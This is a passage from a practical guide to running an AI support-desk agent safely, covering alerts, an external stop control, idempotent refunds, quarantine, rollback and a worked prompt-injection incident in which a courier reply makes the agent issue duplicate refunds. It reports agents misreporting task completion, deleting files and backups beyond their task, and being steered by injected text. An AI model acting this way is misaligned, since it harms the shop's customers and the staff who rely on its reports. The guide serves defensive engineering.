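| The prompt | A new warning may cause refusals, and a new layout may change which instruction the model follows | The same runs |
| A tool or its description | The model reads new text and may have a new action available | The inventory, the tool-call checks and the runs that use that tool |
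| A permission | The same injection may now do more harm | The permission tests and the order of priorities |

Permission changes are easy to miss because the model's behaviour stays the same. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, an Australian government policy, tells agencies to monitor changes in authorisations as well as the agents themselves. The shop could set its release process to block any change to the four items in the table until the matching tests have run.

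### Alerts

Some faults will get past every test, so the live desk needs alerts. These should run outside the agent, because agents often fail to act on evidence of a fault. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed agent runs, none of which they describe as an attack. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the faulty state. A language model made these judgements from the full records, so the percentages are approximate.

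A simple alert could easily have caught the failure in their opening example. An agent had to ask a colleague where some code was. It renamed its own account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The support desk could use these alerts:

| What to count | What an unusual value may mean |
|---|---|
| Tool calls per ticket | The agent is repeating itself |
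| Cost per ticket and per hour | Outside text is prolonging runs, or a tool is returning huge results |
| Unreadable answers and rejected tool calls | An injection is corrupting output, or someone is trying out an attack |
| Tickets without an outcome after 30 minutes | The queue has stalled, or the agent is refusing work |
| Emails received minus tickets opened | The desk is losing emails |
| Refunds at the payment provider minus refunds in the shop's records | A payment went through late or twice |

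David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give the shop an early warning.

The "outcome" in the fourth row should be a change in the shop's records, because a final message is weak evidence of what happened. In 26 of 58 runs of one agent system, a provider's content filter ended the run, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found this by searching the text of the raw logs, so the finding doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

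A lower alert threshold detects attacks sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the desk normally rejects an average of 10 answers a day and the rejections occur independently. Without an attack, the daily count will reach 15 about once every 12 days and 20 less than once every nine months. Setting the threshold at 20 will therefore save staff time but miss a small attack. A single duplicate refund should trigger an alert immediately, because it should never happen.

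### A stop control outside the model

When an alert turns out to be real, someone must be able to stop the desk without relying on the agent to follow a stop instruction. The stop control should disable the agent's credentials, pause the queue and cancel waiting jobs, while the mail server keeps accepting customers' emails so that none are lost.

The shop should test this control on the staged system. The tester starts a long ticket, uses the control in the middle of a tool call, and checks that no new call succeeds, including calls from sub-agents. The tester should also try any revoked credential to confirm that it no longer works, because Cline once deleted the wrong token. The control can't recall a payment request that has already been sent, so the desk has to treat that request as unresolved.

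### Retrying an action safely

If a refund request times out, the shop doesn't know whether the customer has the money. As with the duplicate LinkedIn post described earlier, checking before retrying may not prevent a second refund. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that checking alone can't prevent every duplicate, because a request that never arrived looks the same as a slow one until the slow one goes through. Waiting solves this only if the shop knows the longest possible delay.

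The strongest models in the study duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when a quick check could reveal what had happened, but in 56% when the request was slow. When every service accepted an idempotency key, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so operators can't rely on those reports to detect duplicates.

*UndoBench* (2026) found no duplicates in 960 trials when the receiving service itself discarded repeated requests. This works only if the shop's payment provider offers the feature, which the shop should confirm with a test.

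Preventing duplicates still doesn't tell the shop whether the action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a program that handles this in four steps:

1. Before the call, the program writes the intended action to a ledger, a permanent record outside the model.
2. It marks the action as in progress and sends the request with its key.
3. After a confirmation, it marks the action as complete.
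4. After a crash, it looks up each unfinished action at the receiving service and records whether the action happened, didn't happen or remains unknown.

In 200 cases where a request was repeated after a crash, the full program caused no duplicates, while each of the simpler versions caused 117. Without the lookup in step 4, the program still caused no duplicates, but it couldn't determine what had happened in any of 100 crashes that came after the action.

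The full program handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, a slowdown that a support desk would hardly notice. It also did not mark an action as complete unless it could save the evidence, so faults in saving evidence left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. Xu replayed saved model responses against a test database, so these counts measure the program's reliability, not its resistance to injections. The support desk should pass any refund with an unknown result to a person.

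### Quarantine and restoration

Before restarting, the shop has to quarantine the text that caused the fault by moving the email or tool result, along with every note, summary and ticket derived from it, to a place that no model reads. Staff should keep these items, because deleting them would destroy the evidence.

Restoring an earlier state is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that resetting the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The same would happen at the desk if staff restored the notes but left the injected email in the queue.

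A restore can also be incomplete. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a full rollback has to cover not only files but also the abandoned turns in the session history, unfinished writes to memory, and the cached calculations that an inference server keeps to save time. In 25 of 63 audited cases, cached calculations from an abandoned conversation changed a protected decision, even though the new request no longer contained that conversation's text. An organization that hosts its own model should clear this cache as part of a rollback.

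The backup has to be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach. When Claude Code deleted the 48,000 files, it also deleted the saved versions in the Git repository. The shop should also keep copies from several dates, since last night's copy may already contain the bad note. It should practise restoring one of them.

The refund ledger is an exception. If staff restored it from an old copy, it would be missing the refunds paid since then, and the desk might pay them again. Staff should instead correct the ledger by adding entries based on the payment provider's records.

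### An incident at the support desk

Suppose that, a week after the courier updates its tool, the desk pays some refunds twice. The morning might go like this:

| Time | What happens | What the staff learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | The comparison with the payment provider raises an alert | Three orders have two refunds for the same lamp |
| 10:08 | An employee uses the stop control, then tries a test refund with the agent's credential | The refund fails, so the credential is off |
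| 10:15 | Staff copy the prompts, tool calls and ledger to separate storage | Nothing can overwrite the evidence |
| 10:40 | They search the logs for text that the three runs have in common | All three read a courier reply with the same odd passage, and nine other tickets did too |
| 11:00 | They quarantine the replies and two customer notes that the agent wrote after reading them | No model can read the passage again |
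| 12:30 | They check the payment provider once more | A slow fourth refund has gone through, so the shop has overpaid 160 euros |

The staff then rerun one ticket on the copy of the desk. The agent requests a second refund in 8 of 10 runs with the passage and in none without it. If the passage made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand such tests.

The logs also show that, after reading the passage, the agent opened a second ticket for the same lamp. The idempotency key and the check for earlier refunds both used the ticket number, so the desk and the payment provider treated the second refund as a new request.

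The shop now bases the key and the check on the order number and the item, which prevents a second payment whatever the agent requests. It also converts the courier's reply to one of a few fixed status codes before the model sees it, so the passage can't reach the model that way. A new filter for the passage would have been quicker to add but would have left the faulty key in place.

To recover, the staff restore the two notes from a copy made before the first bad reply and add back any genuine changes made since then. They correct the ledger and ask the payment provider whether it can reverse the four extra refunds. They also read the nine other tickets, because the same passage may have caused a fault that the alert doesn't cover.

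The desk has recovered when the staff can confirm four things:

- The payment provider has no pending requests, and its total matches the corrected ledger.
- Every email that arrived during the stop has one ticket and one reply.
- The clean test emails fail no more often than they did before the incident.
- The restored notes contain nothing from the quarantined replies.

The agent then gets a new credential. For the first day, it drafts refunds for a person to approve, and it gets its old limits back only if no alerts fire.

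### Turning the incident into a regression test

A regression test checks that an old fault hasn't come back. The shop can build two from this incident.

The first test doesn't need a model. It sends two refund calls for the same lamp under different ticket numbers and checks that exactly one payment is made. The tester runs it once on the old version of the desk, where it should fail, and once on the repaired version, where it should pass. The test also covers any other wording that might lead the agent to make the same mistake.

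The second test uses the model. The tester restores the starting state, replays the saved courier reply and expects one ticket, one refund and one reply to the customer. On the old version, three runs would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because it occurred about 80% of the time. Rarer faults need more runs. If the agent still requested a second refund 5% of the time, the tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The test should record the agent's requests as well as the payments, because otherwise the repaired key would hide the agent's mistake.

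The saved passage belongs in a private test set. The set should also include attacks that adapt to the desk's current defences, because a future model may resist this passage but follow a different one. Both regression tests should run before any change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions goes live.
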